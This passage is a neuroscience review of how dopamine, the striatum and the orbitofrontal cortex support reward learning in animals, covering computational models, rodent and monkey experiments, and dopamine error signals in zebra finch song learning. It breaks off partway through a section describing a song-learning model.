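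PVLV also handles irregular delays between cue and reward. A dog learns that the jingle of a leash means a walk, even if its owner stops on the way to check email. Simple temporal-difference learning passes value back through a chain of intermediate steps, which irregular events can break. The contrast is weaker for versions with long eligibility traces, and O'Reilly and colleagues concede that these can reproduce some of the same recordings. PVLV can only learn about a cue that is still active in the brain when the reward comes, so if the cue ends early, another region has to hold it in memory. As this predicts, animals need the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to learn when the cue ends before the reward, but not when it lasts until the reward.

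Timing is harder for PVLV to explain. *Timing and expectation of reward*, which presents a competing model, objects that PVLV doesn't explain how its timing signal adapts to different delays, and that it predicts an early reward would still produce a weakened burst of dopamine. That prediction may count in PVLV's favour, because Mollick and colleagues cite recordings in which the burst gets larger the earlier the reward comes.

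PVLV locates r in the brain but doesn't explain how the brain computes it. In their simulations, O'Reilly and colleagues set the hypothalamic layer to 1 for reward, 0.5 for no reward and 0 for punishment. Fujita and colleagues likewise chose rewards of 1 and 2 for reaching goals. A fuller model would have to replace these numbers with something like the fall in drive.

### Dopamine when there is no task

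A mouse exploring an empty box receives no explicit reward, but its dopamine still rises and falls. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) asked whether mice learn from these fluctuations. They recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the dorsal striatum, while 14 mice explored a featureless arena in the dark. They used a depth camera and a machine learning program to divide the animals' behaviour into short, recurring movements called "syllables", such as a particular way of rearing or turning. The mice commonly used 37 syllables, with a median length of 0.4 seconds.

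Nearly every syllable came with a rise in dopamine about as large as the rise when a mouse ate a chocolate chip it had unexpectedly found. The size of the rise was only weakly related to which movement the mouse was making. But after an unusually large rise, the mouse used the same syllable more often over the next few minutes, and its choice of movements was less predictable for a few seconds.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers stimulated dopamine fibres whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable, with pulses calibrated to match the natural rises. They did this for six syllables in 20 mice, and used 12 mice without the light-sensitive protein as controls. The stimulated mice used the chosen syllables more, even after the stimulation ended. Learning varied a good deal, and only nine of the 20 increased their use of these syllables more than every control mouse did. Mice whose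 behaviour followed their natural dopamine more closely tended to learn more from the stimulation (correlation 0.51).

When the researchers delivered pulses only during the fastest quarter of a syllable's performances, the mouse later performed that syllable faster, and when they delivered them only during the slowest quarter, it performed the syllable more slowly. The pulses did not trigger movements directly.

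Markowitz and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose syllables that would maximise dopamine. It learned transitions between syllables similar to those of real mice. The version that treated dopamine as reward (r) fitted the data better than the version they tested that treated it as prediction error (δ), but they caution that other versions based on prediction errors also fit.

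The stimulation shows that a natural-sized pulse of dopamine can reinforce a movement without food, drink or any outside cue. The natural rises plausibly do the same, but the evidence for that is correlational. The experiment also doesn't establish what the rises measure, and they could come from the motor system or reflect surprise about sensations or actions. Markowitz and colleagues think random fluctuation is unlikely, because the behaviour changed in characteristic ways over a session. Calling these rises an internal reward for exploring is premature until someone finds their source, even though they seem to affect behaviour as a reward does.

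### Rival accounts of the error

Some researchers argue that dopamine signals prediction errors about more than value. Takahashi and colleagues (2017) gave rats flavoured milk and sometimes switched the flavour without changing the amount. The rats liked both flavours equally, so the switch should have caused no error about value, but dopamine neurons still responded to it. In a follow-up, *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker reported that the pattern of activity across a group of these neurons carried information about which outcome had caused the surprise.

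One reply is that dopamine neurons respond briefly to almost any striking event before their firing settles to reflect value. That could explain a response to a new flavour, but not why the pattern differs between flavours. Another reply is that dopamine still reflects value, but the brain has a separate expectation for each type of reward. The model by Mollick and colleagues works this way and combines the types only at the last step. If a rat expects chocolate and gets vanilla, the model treats the vanilla as an unexpected reward and the chocolate as a missing one. The burst of firing for the vanilla would come slightly before the dip for the chocolate, so they need not cancel. Stalnaker's result is also hard to reconcile with the effects of artificial stimulation, which drives many dopamine neurons at once and destroys any fine pattern, yet can still help animals learn about the sensory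 features of an event.

Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued, more radically, that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find what caused it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response grew as they got used to it. Prediction-error theory does not predict this growth. A simpler explanation might be that mice first have to learn what the taste is worth, as Weber, Yee and colleagues' view of taste would imply.

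Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal by adding extra rewards between trials in which an odour predicted a reward. The dopamine response to the odour fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different odour signalled them. The retrospective model wrongly predicts a fall in both cases, since the original odour now precedes a smaller share of all rewards. A temporal-difference model can account for both results if it treats the wait between trials as a situation with its own value. This favours the prediction-error theory, but also shows how much the theory depends on which situations the modeller chooses.

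Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that appears not to depend on value at all. Their mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action a mouse took and the action it was expected to take. If a mouse goes left after a certain sound 60% of the time, going left produces an error of 0.4. When that rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.1. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the action, whether or not a reward follows.

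Learning from action prediction errors alone would make the mouse repeat its mistakes. Greenstreet and colleagues found that action prediction errors could support learning from reward only if ordinary reward prediction errors worked alongside them, so their account adds a second teaching signal and keeps the first. Markowitz and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their exploring mice, but one of their results fits it poorly. An action prediction error should be larger for a surprising choice, yet the dopamine that accompanied a syllable did not depend on how predictable that syllable was from the one before.

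### Values and habits, not a reward function

According to *Safety out of control*, the ventral striatum is a leading candidate for storing the values of situations, while parts of the dorsal striatum contribute to choosing actions. In the brain-imaging study *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain*, Pauli, Gentile and colleagues (2019) found that some parts of the human striatum also encode predictions of one stimulus from another, separately from predictions of value.

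This learning changes stored values, not the reward function. In the thirst example, the drive model gave a drink a reward of 0.39 when the animal was short of water and −0.15 when it had drunk enough. The same rule produced both rewards, and its output changes as soon as the state of the body does. A value stored in the striatum changes only through new prediction errors. If a tone has a stored value of 0.39 when the animal finishes drinking, the tone keeps that value until further experience lowers it. Conversely, if the tone stops predicting water, its value falls to zero, even though water is still as rewarding to a thirsty animal as before.

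Animals can sometimes predict reward better than stored values alone would allow. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* reports that dopamine neurons in rats responded to the value of cues that had never been paired with reward. The rats could only have inferred that value from what they knew about other cues. The prediction error these neurons carry can therefore draw on knowledge of how events are connected, as well as on stored values.

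Action tendencies depend less directly on reward than values do. If action prediction errors work as Greenstreet and colleagues propose, a mouse may turn left partly because it has often turned left before. An observer who inferred the mouse's rewards from its choices would then wrongly conclude that the mouse finds turning left rewarding in itself.

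## What does the orbitofrontal cortex add?

An animal can sometimes adjust its behaviour to a change in its needs before its stored values catch up. For example, a rat that has just eaten its fill of one food may lose interest in a light that predicts that food, before it has had a chance to learn that the food now brings little reward. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, helps make this adjustment possible, but neuroscientists disagree about what its neurons represent.

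### What reaches the OFC

The OFC receives information about the things an animal perceives and their value. *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making* (Rao, Six and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the few frontal regions with direct input from all five senses. In primates, taste and smell signals come from the first cortical areas that process them, while visual and auditory signals come mostly from later areas, including those that recognise objects and faces. The amygdala provides information about emotional significance, the hypothalamus about bodily states such as hunger, the ventral striatum and dopamine neurons about reward, and the hippocampus about memory and context. The OFC can influence action through the signals it sends to the striatum and other frontal regions.

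Much of the evidence below comes from rats and mice, whose OFC lacks a layer of small cells found in most of the primate OFC. Some anatomists think the rodent OFC corresponds to just one small area of the human OFC, and others doubt that the two are comparable at all.

### Recomputing a value

Suppose a light predicts a food pellet with probability 0.8, and the pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. The light is then worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Now the rat eats pellets until it is full, so another pellet is worth only 0.1. The table compares a rat that stores a single value for the light with a rat that recalculates it. The learning rate is 0.5.

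| | Hungry | Just after the meal | After four more trials while full (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value of the light | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Recomputed value of the light | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

To recompute, the rat must keep track of how likely the pellet is after the light separately from what a pellet is worth now. Theorists call this approach *model-based*, because it uses a model of what leads to what, and they call learning from stored values *model-free*. Psychologists distinguish the two by *devaluation*, in which they lower a food's value and then test the animal, ideally before it gets that food again.

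*Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* describes such a test in five monkeys that had learned which images led to which foods. The researchers let a monkey eat its fill of one food, then offered it choices between images. Monkeys normally switched to the images for the other food. In some sessions, the researchers used a drug to silence one of two parts of the OFC, about 5 mm apart. Silencing the rear part (area 13) impaired the switch only if done before the meal, and silencing the front part (area 11) only if done after it. Area 13 therefore seems to help update a food's value, and area 11 to help apply the new value to a choice. The amygdala resembles area 13, since Wellman and colleagues (2005) found that monkeys needed it during the meal but not during the choices.

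These results link the OFC to recomputed values. A monkey relying only on stored values would have kept choosing the old images, because it had not yet learned anything new about them.

### Three accounts of what OFC neurons represent

According to one account, the OFC places different goods on a common scale so that an animal can compare them. The main evidence comes from an experiment by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) describe in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition*. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of juice A as equal to two drops of juice B, and has to choose between one drop of A and three of B. Measured in drops of B, the offers are worth 2 and 3, so it usually takes B. The firing of some OFC neurons varied with the value of one particular offer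 (the 2 or the 3), that of others with the value of the chosen option (3), and that of others with which juice the monkey chose (B).

Wilson and colleagues (2014) proposed instead that the OFC represents the current stage of a task, including features that the animal cannot see. Suppose pressing a lever gives a reward of 1 after a high tone and nothing after a low tone. The tone stops before the rat can press, so the lever looks the same in both cases. A rat that treats them as one situation will learn a value of about 0.5 and press too often after the low tone. A rat that keeps track of which tone played will learn values of 1 and 0 with the same learning rule. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 paper on the rival theories, calls this kind of representation a "cognitive map", meaning a map of a task's states and the transitions between them.

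The main experiment supporting this account used brain imaging in people. As *Diminished State Space Theory of Human Aging* describes it, participants performed a task with 16 states, in which they had to remember past events and know which phase they were in. Activity patterns in the OFC contained information about their position in the task that they could not observe directly. But *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* offers weaker support. It reports an imaging experiment that varied hidden states and expected value separately, and found robust evidence of expected value in the OFC but only limited evidence of hidden states, which appeared more clearly in other regions.

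On the third account, the OFC carries an expectation of a specific outcome, such as a peanut with its particular taste, and not just of something good. The devaluation experiment with monkeys is good evidence for this, because eating one food made the images associated with it less attractive than those associated with the other food. A monkey that had stored only a value for each image, such as 0.8, could not have known which values to lower.

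The accounts overlap, because a map of a task can include its outcomes, and an animal can calculate economic value from an expected outcome. They differ more clearly in what they predict when the OFC is silenced. If economic choice depends on values computed in the OFC, silencing it should disrupt any choice between two goods, but familiar choices might survive if the OFC mainly supplies a map or an expected outcome.

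### Silencing in rats, stimulation in monkeys

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, found that using light to silence the lateral (outer) OFC did not change rats' familiar choices. The rats chose between different amounts of two kinds of food pellet, shown by symbols on two screens. The same silencing disrupted the rats' response to devaluation in a separate task, so it was evidently strong enough to affect behavior. A follow-up, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), found that silencing the medial (inner) OFC didn't change the rats' choices either.

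Experiments on monkeys suggest otherwise. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues electrically stimulated the OFC while monkeys chose between juices. Neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so an electrode can't stimulate one group alone. The researchers worked around this in two ways.

In one experiment, monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A strong current applied to the orbitofrontal cortex during either offer shifted choices towards the other, as if it had disrupted the valuation in progress. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, also made their choices more variable.

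The other experiment used a weaker current and showed both offers together. It relied on OFC neurons adjusting their sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Suppose the value of juice A varies from 0 to 10 in a session and that of juice B from 0 to 4, and each group of neurons spreads the same 20 spikes per second over its range. If the current adds two spikes per second to both groups, it raises the value of A by 1 unit but that of B by only 0.4, so it should favour A by 0.6. Over 97 sessions in two monkeys, stimulation tended to shift choices towards the juice with the wider range. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison between offers without changing their values.

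The results may conflict partly because the methods differ. Stimulation adds a false signal, while silencing removes a real one. If the circuit that makes the decision normally receives input from the OFC, a false signal could bias the decision even if the circuit could work without that input. So the monkey results show that OFC activity can influence choices, but not that choices require it.

A difference between rodents and primates cannot be the whole explanation, because silencing the OFC disrupts choice in some rodent studies but not others. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that mice chose erratically between juices when researchers silenced their lateral OFC. However, the mice identified the offers by smell, and the researchers could not rule out that silencing had impaired that sense. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*,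 rats also chose worse when researchers inhibited either the OFC or part of the dorsal striatum while the animals were evaluating cues.

A more promising explanation is that an animal needs its OFC when a choice depends on new information. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019) gave 13 trained rats one of the two pellets to eat before the choice task. With the OFC working, rats that had eaten the pellet they liked less usually shifted away from it (10 of 11 sessions), as devaluation predicts. Rats that had eaten their favourite more often shifted further towards it (9 of 13), as a few crisps can make someone want more. Overall, the rats' earlier preference predicted the direction of the shift in 19 of 24 sessions, but in only 10 of 23, about chance, when the OFC was silenced during the choices. The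 normal effect was already present in the first 20 trials and didn't grow afterwards, so the rats had not relearned the pellet's value by eating more of it.

*Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) then tested two kinds of novelty. Rats easily chose between new amounts of a familiar pair, such as three pellets of one kind and six of another, with or without a working OFC. But with a new pairing of two familiar pellets, even normal rats took a while to settle on a preference, and silencing the lateral OFC made this worse. If rats stored a single value for each symbol, they could have compared any two straight away. The results suggest that rats build a framework for comparing particular goods and need the lateral OFC to build or revise it, but not to use it afterwards.

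This could also explain the monkey results, if the monkeys were revising their preferences from one session to the next. They chose between many pairs of juices, in varying amounts. A direct test would be to train a monkey for a long time on one pair, in a fixed range of amounts, and see whether stimulation still changes its choices. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) reach a related conclusion about rats in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*.

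### A random network that keeps track of a task

None of these experiments explains how a network of neurons could come to represent the stages of a task in the first place. Zhang and colleagues built a model in which much of this happens without training. In place of the OFC it has 500 simulated neurons with sparse, random connections that never change. The activity x of neuron i follows

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ + inputᵢ + noise

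The first term on the right makes activity fade at a speed set by τ. The second adds up the firing rates y of the other neurons, weighted by the connections w and scaled by an overall gain g. Since activity keeps circulating, the pattern at any moment depends on the combination of recent events. Modellers call such a network a *reservoir*.

Learning changes only the connections from the reservoir to two output neurons, one for each possible choice:

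Δwᵢₖ = η(r − E[r])(yᵢ − y_th)zₖ

Here r − E[r] is the prediction error, y_th is a threshold, and z is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other. This is a version of the three-factor rule. Zhang and colleagues set η to 0.001 and y_th to 0.2. If the reward is 1 and the expected reward is 0.6, a neuron firing at 0.7 strengthens its connection to the chosen option by 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0002, and a neuron firing at 0.1 weakens its connection by 0.00004. The model then rescales the connections so they don't grow without limit.

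The researchers gave this network a reversal task. One of two options, A or B, is rewarded, and the rewarded option switches every 100 trials. The reservoir's inputs are the last choice and whether it was rewarded, and the output is the next choice.

| Last trial | Best next choice |
|---|---|
| A, rewarded | A |
| A, not rewarded | B |
| B, rewarded | B |
| B, not rewarded | A |

These four rules hold whichever option is currently rewarded. Some neurons in the reservoir happen to respond to a combination, such as "A and reward". Their connection to choice A strengthens when A is rewarded and hardly changes when B is rewarded, because these neurons are mostly silent then. The network therefore adapts faster with each reversal, as healthy animals do. After enough training, it can handle reversals with learning switched off.

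When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward input to the reservoir, this improvement disappeared. The reward still reached the learning rule as r, but it no longer affected the pattern of activity, so the neurons could only distinguish A from B. Their connections to choice A strengthened while A was rewarded and weakened while B was rewarded, so each reversal undid what the network had just learned. In this model, reward thus both trains the output connections and forms part of the current situation that the network has to represent.

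Some animals with OFC damage also fail to get faster at reversals. This gives the model only limited support, because later studies found no such deficit when the damage spared nerve fibres that pass through or near the OFC. Zhang and colleagues reply that these fibres probably carry the reward information, and that neighbouring regions could use it when only the OFC is damaged. If so, the model's claim about reward input could still hold, but there would be less reason to think the reservoir has to be the OFC.

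A harder task had two steps. Option A1 led to B1 80% of the time and to B2 otherwise, and A2 did the reverse. One of B1 and B2 was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Suppose the network chooses A1, lands on B2 by chance and gets a reward. If B2 is now the better outcome, the network should switch to A2, which leads to a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.32 for A1. The full network learned to switch in such cases, and the network without reward input switched much less often. Zhang and colleagues accept that this counts as a model-free method, because the network only learns which choice should follow each combination of events, although its behavior resembles planning with a model of the task.

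They also found that the reservoir contained neurons much like those Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had recorded. When given the sizes of two offers, its untrained neurons fell into nine of the ten categories in the monkey study, including offer value, chosen value and chosen juice. Since a random mixture of inputs about reward can produce value neurons, finding them in the OFC doesn't establish that the region's function is to compute value.

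Random mixing is limited by the number of neurons. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have over a million combinations, far more than 500 neurons could represent clearly. The model's performance varied considerably from run to run, and its learning rule failed when the task required information from earlier trials. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the connections inside the reservoir learn as well.

### Learning how to learn

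Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied this kind of learning. In meta-reinforcement learning, a slow learning process spread over many sessions produces a faster one that works from trial to trial. In their computer model, the connections within a recurrent network change only at the end of each 500-trial session, so during a session the network can adapt to new rewards only through its circulating activity. The slow process therefore favours connections that make this activity track which option has recently been yielding rewards.

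Mice did a similar task. They licked one of two spouts for water, and the chance that each spout would be loaded on a trial (0.6 and 0.1, for example) changed every 60–80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards. Hattori and colleagues then interfered with the OFC in two ways:

- They used a light-sensitive protein to block an enzyme that OFC connections need in order to strengthen. Doing this after every choice for 30 sessions slowed the mice's progress in learning to use recent rewards. In mice that were already experts, it had no detectable effect.
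- In expert mice, they silenced OFC activity before about 13% of choices. On those trials the mice largely stopped using recent rewards and relied more on a preference for one side. They mostly recovered on the next trials.

In experts, the OFC's activity seems to carry the values that change from trial to trial, while slower changes in its connections set how it calculates them. Its activity also reflected these values more consistently as training went on. Hattori and colleagues did not test every kind of change in connections, and learning slowed rather than stopped, so other regions probably contribute. They suggest that the "critic", which evaluates performance in their computer model, may correspond to areas outside the OFC.

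The expert mice needed their OFC even though the task was well practised. This is still consistent with Gardner and colleagues' explanation, because the rewards kept changing and each choice depended on new information. The finding is harder to reconcile with Miller and colleagues' view that OFC values guide learning but not choice. The results also count against a reservoir whose internal connections never change, unless the output connections that change during learning in Zhang and colleagues' model are inside the OFC.

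*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of learning to changes in activity patterns in the prefrontal cortex, the larger region that contains the OFC. Rao and colleagues propose that sensory areas send the OFC a compressed summary of what matters in a task, and that the OFC sends back teaching signals that change how those areas respond. In a brain-imaging experiment, people had to learn which touches brought reward. When the rule reversed, communication between the lateral OFC and the touch area of the cortex briefly increased, and the OFC responded first. The timing fits a teaching signal, but Rao and colleagues say that only a causal experiment could confirm the signal's direction.

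### A map, a value function or a reward function?

The example of the light and the pellet shows how these possibilities differ. A map of the task includes the 0.8 chance that a pellet follows the light. The reward function makes a pellet worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0.1 to a full one. The value function multiplies the two, so the light is worth 0.8 to the hungry rat and 0.08 to the full one.

In *‘Proactive’ use of cue-context congruence for building reinforcement learning’s reward function*, Zsuga, Biro and colleagues (2016) argue from anatomy and earlier experiments that the OFC builds the reward function R(s, a, s′), the reward for moving from situation s to s′ by action a. This is plausible if it means a learned prediction of what reward a situation will bring, but less plausible as an account of what makes food rewarding. Gardner and colleagues (2019) note that animals without a working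 OFC can usually still adjust when they experience a changed reward directly, even after devaluation. Some other part of the brain must therefore evaluate a pellet in the mouth, presumably the circuits for taste and bodily need that reduce drive.

The OFC doesn't look like the main store of values either, because familiar choices can remain intact without it. Its effect on dopamine is also hard to explain if its main role is to store values. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* describes an earlier experiment in which damage to the OFC largely abolished the dopamine response to a missing reward. The researchers had expected the OFC to supply dopamine neurons with values, but the overall pattern of changes did not fit that explanation.

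The best-supported answer is closest to the map idea, but the map would have to include more than task stages, because several studies find that OFC activity reflects value more strongly than stage. The OFC seems to help link situations to the particular outcomes they lead to and to what those outcomes are currently worth, so that an animal can work out a new value before learning it from experience. In the example, the OFC helps the rat get from 0.8 to 0.08, but the 0.1 comes from elsewhere. Experiments with juice and pellets don't show whether the OFC can also assign worth to a newly acquired goal, such as a career, that isn't evaluated by any circuit for bodily need.

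## How does a young songbird reward itself for singing well?

A young male zebra finch learns to sing by copying an adult male, known as his tutor. He memorises the tutor's song and later judges his own practice against it. Nobody feeds him for singing well, and the song meets no bodily need that could turn it into a reward.

Young zebra finches memorise their tutor's song and practise singing it largely at different ages. Most have memorised it by about 35 days after hatching. They begin to babble at around 30 days, and from about day 40 they practise *syllables*, the short bursts of sound that make up a song. The song settles into its adult form at around 90 days. If researchers separate a bird from his tutor once he has memorised the song, he will still work towards it from memory, as long as he can hear himself.

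### From the ear to dopamine

To learn by trial and error, the bird has to get information about how well he sang into the circuit that adjusts his singing. The likely route has three steps:

1. Auditory areas of the forebrain send signals to a small region called the ventral intermediate arcopallium (AIV).
2. AIV sends signals to dopamine neurons in the midbrain, including those in the ventral tegmental area.
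3. These neurons release dopamine into Area X, a song-specialised part of the bird's basal ganglia that includes cells like those of the mammalian striatum.

Area X then influences the regions that control singing, by way of the thalamus and a forebrain region called LMAN.

In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (2014), Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues traced the first two steps with dyes and viruses that label nerve fibres. They then destroyed part of AIV in 17 young birds that had heard a tutor but had not yet begun to copy him. As adults, these birds imitated their tutors less well than siblings with an intact AIV did. The damage didn't immediately change their singing, and damage to a neighbouring region in seven other birds had no detectable effect on copying. AIV therefore seems to matter much more for learning a song than for producing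 one. Its neurons also responded when the researchers disrupted what a bird heard while he was singing, but not when he was silent.

AIV appears to signal mistakes. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used light to stimulate AIV's connections to the ventral tegmental area whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at certain pitches. The bird learned to avoid those pitches.

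### Distorting an adult's song

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether the dopamine neurons respond to such mistakes. A computer monitored the songs of 26 zebra finches. When a bird sang one chosen syllable, the computer played another sound over it a little less than half the time. The sound lasted 50 milliseconds and was as loud as normal song. To the bird, it would have sounded as if he had sung the syllable wrong.

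The researchers recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and 17 of them responded to these errors, including 13 of the 14 confirmed to connect to Area X. Shortly after a distortion, the firing of the 17 neurons fell by an average of 75%. When the computer left the syllable alone, their firing rose by an average of 77% at the moment the distortion would have come. The bird had heard only his normal song, so the rise must depend on what he had come to expect.

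Dopamine neurons show the same pattern when an animal expects juice, but here the quality of the song takes the place of the juice. Researchers call the signal a *performance prediction error*, which is the quality of the current rendition minus the quality expected from recent ones.

In a further test on ten birds, the computer distorted two syllables of the same song, one more often than the other. The table compares the neurons' responses with the errors the theory predicts if a normal syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0.

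| | Often distorted syllable | Rarely distorted syllable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of renditions distorted | 49% | 20% |
| Expected quality | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Predicted error when normal | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Observed rise in firing | 67% | 22% |
| Predicted error when distorted | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Observed fall in firing | 59% | 63% |

The rises in dopamine activity fit the theory well, because a normal rendition was more surprising when distortions were common. The falls barely differ between the syllables, although the theory predicts a larger fall for the rarely distorted one. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that dopamine responses to disappointing rewards also depend only weakly on expectation.

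According to *How Practice Makes Perfect* (Simons Foundation, 2017), the result means that a bird compares his song with both the memorised template, which is his ultimate goal, and a prediction based on recent practice. In the temporal-difference formula, r would come from the comparison with the template, and the expected value that the brain subtracts from r would come from recent practice.

### Is the noise simply unpleasant?

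A burst of sound might be unpleasant in itself. The dopamine neurons could then be responding to a mild punishment, and we would learn little from the experiment about how a bird judges his song.

Two findings count against this. In ten of the birds, the intruding sound was a piece of the bird's own song, played at the wrong point. And when Gadagkar and colleagues played recordings to birds that were not singing, the neurons did not respond differently to distorted and undistorted songs.

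Researchers have also tested what birds will avoid. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* describes an experiment in which landing on one of two perches set off a flashing light. The birds made about 81% of their landings on the other perch, and when the researchers moved the light there, the birds' preference shifted back. Noise doesn't drive birds away from a perch, and McGregor, Grassler and colleagues (2022) note in *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* that it can even attract them. Noise doesn't put them off singing either. In *Undirected singing rate as a non-invasive tool for welfare monitoring*, researchers played brief bursts of white noise over certain versions of a syllable, and 26 birds sang as much on the first day of noise as on the day before.

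So zebra finches probably don't dislike these sounds in general. They might dislike them only while singing, but it is hard to say how a sound that is unpleasant during a song would differ from one that makes the song wrong.

McGregor and colleagues found that songbirds can also change their song in response to a signal they don't hear. They gave adult Bengalese finches, a related species, a mild electrical stimulus on the skin whenever a chosen syllable fell within a certain range of pitch. One bird at first triggered the stimulus on 80% of renditions. By the third day, he had lowered his pitch enough to avoid it on more than 60% of them. His pitch returned to normal within six days after the researchers turned the stimulus off. Across 14 birds that received both treatments, skin stimulation and noise changed the song by similar amounts. Learning from skin stimulation also required LMAN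 and the dopamine supply to Area X.

The circuit that learns songs can therefore also learn from a stimulus unrelated to how the song sounds. Noise changes a bird's song through this circuit, but that alone is weak evidence that the bird hears the noise as a singing error. Recordings of birds that sing undisturbed avoid this problem.

### Dopamine in birds that are still learning

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) recorded six young males between days 61 and 100. The birds had grown up with their parents and then practised alone. A fluorescent sensor in Area X measured the dopamine level each time a bird sang one of his syllables. The recordings covered 25 syllables in total.

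The researchers described the sound of each rendition with 124 measurements, which they condensed to 23. They used the typical version the bird sang after day 90 as his target, and compared each rendition's distance from this target with the average distance of the previous 11. For example, a rendition 5 units from the target counts as relatively good if the previous 11 were on average 6 units away. If that average has fallen to 4 a few weeks later, the same sound counts as relatively poor.

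Dopamine followed this relative measure. It rose after the best tenth of each day's renditions in 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth in all 25. For 22 syllables, a statistical model that included the quality of earlier renditions explained dopamine better than one that included only the current rendition. But the signal is noisy. On average, the quality of the current and previous 11 renditions accounted for only about 1% of the variation in dopamine from one rendition to the next, so the pattern shows mainly in averages over many renditions.

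Kasdin and colleagues then asked whether dopamine predicts how a song will change. In each block of 150 renditions, they found the change in sound that most closely accompanied higher dopamine, such as a slightly higher pitch. Over the next 600 renditions that day, the song tended to move in that direction. The average movement was modest, at 15% of the distance the song moved towards its adult form. When a song changed course sharply, dopamine correlated with the new direction but not with the old one. This suggests that dopamine does more than reflect progress the bird has already made.

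*Nature*, which published the study, later issued a correction. According to *Author correction: Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, a file conversion had clipped the loudest parts of the sound in 15.9% of the audio data. The researchers repeated all their analyses with the intact recordings and amended some text and figures, but they say the conclusions stand. The counts given here come from the original version.

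A more basic problem is that the target was the bird's own adult song, not his tutor's. Suppose dopamine rose and fell at random, and each rise reinforced whatever the bird had just sung. His song would drift towards the renditions that happened to come with more dopamine, so those renditions would be closer to his adult song even though his brain had never compared anything with a memory of the tutor's song.

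Random rises would not easily explain why dopamine also depends on the quality of earlier renditions. Kasdin and colleagues looked at three syllables in which a bird was just beginning to include a feature of the tutor's syllable. On a day when about half the renditions had the feature, those renditions came with more dopamine than the ones without it, for all three syllables. This is the study's most direct evidence that dopamine reflects a match with the tutor. But it covers only three syllables, and the researchers chose features that survived into the adult song, so it doesn't fully rule out random rises.

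The recordings are also correlational, though earlier experiments in adults showed cause and effect. When researchers stimulated the dopamine fibres in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, he began to sing it higher. Kasdin and colleagues say that proving cause and effect in natural song learning would require raising or lowering dopamine for particular syllables while young birds are still practising. Such an experiment could also help show whether a bird's target is a stored memory of his tutor's song. If extra dopamine led him away from that song and he returned to it afterwards, a stored memory would be the natural explanation.

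Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, independently found that dopamine in Area X follows the quality of a young bird's song as he learns. They also found that the firing of midbrain neurons is only one cause of dopamine release there. Another chemical, acetylcholine, triggers release locally, and both chemicals are important for learning the song. The amount of dopamine in Area X is therefore not a pure readout of the midbrain's error signal. This may matter for Kasdin and colleagues' recordings, because dopamine in Area X rises whenever a bird sings. They subtracted the average rise for each syllable on each day before looking for errors. (*Nature* corrected this study too. Briefly's *Author Correction* reproduces a notice that a processing error had matched some durations and amplitudes to the wrong dopamine traces in two panels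 of a figure.)

### How a memory could produce a reward

None of these recordings shows how the brain compares a song with a memory. In a preprint, Gong and colleagues propose that a single circuit could both store the tutor's song and detect errors, and they test this idea in computer simulations.

The model circuit receives sound and input from HVC, a region that helps control singing. In adult birds, particular HVC neurons fire at particular moments in the song, so their activity indicates which part the bird is singing. HVC neurons in young birds also respond to the tutor's song, so Gong and colleagues assume that the same timing signal is available while the young bird listens.

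The model then works in four steps:

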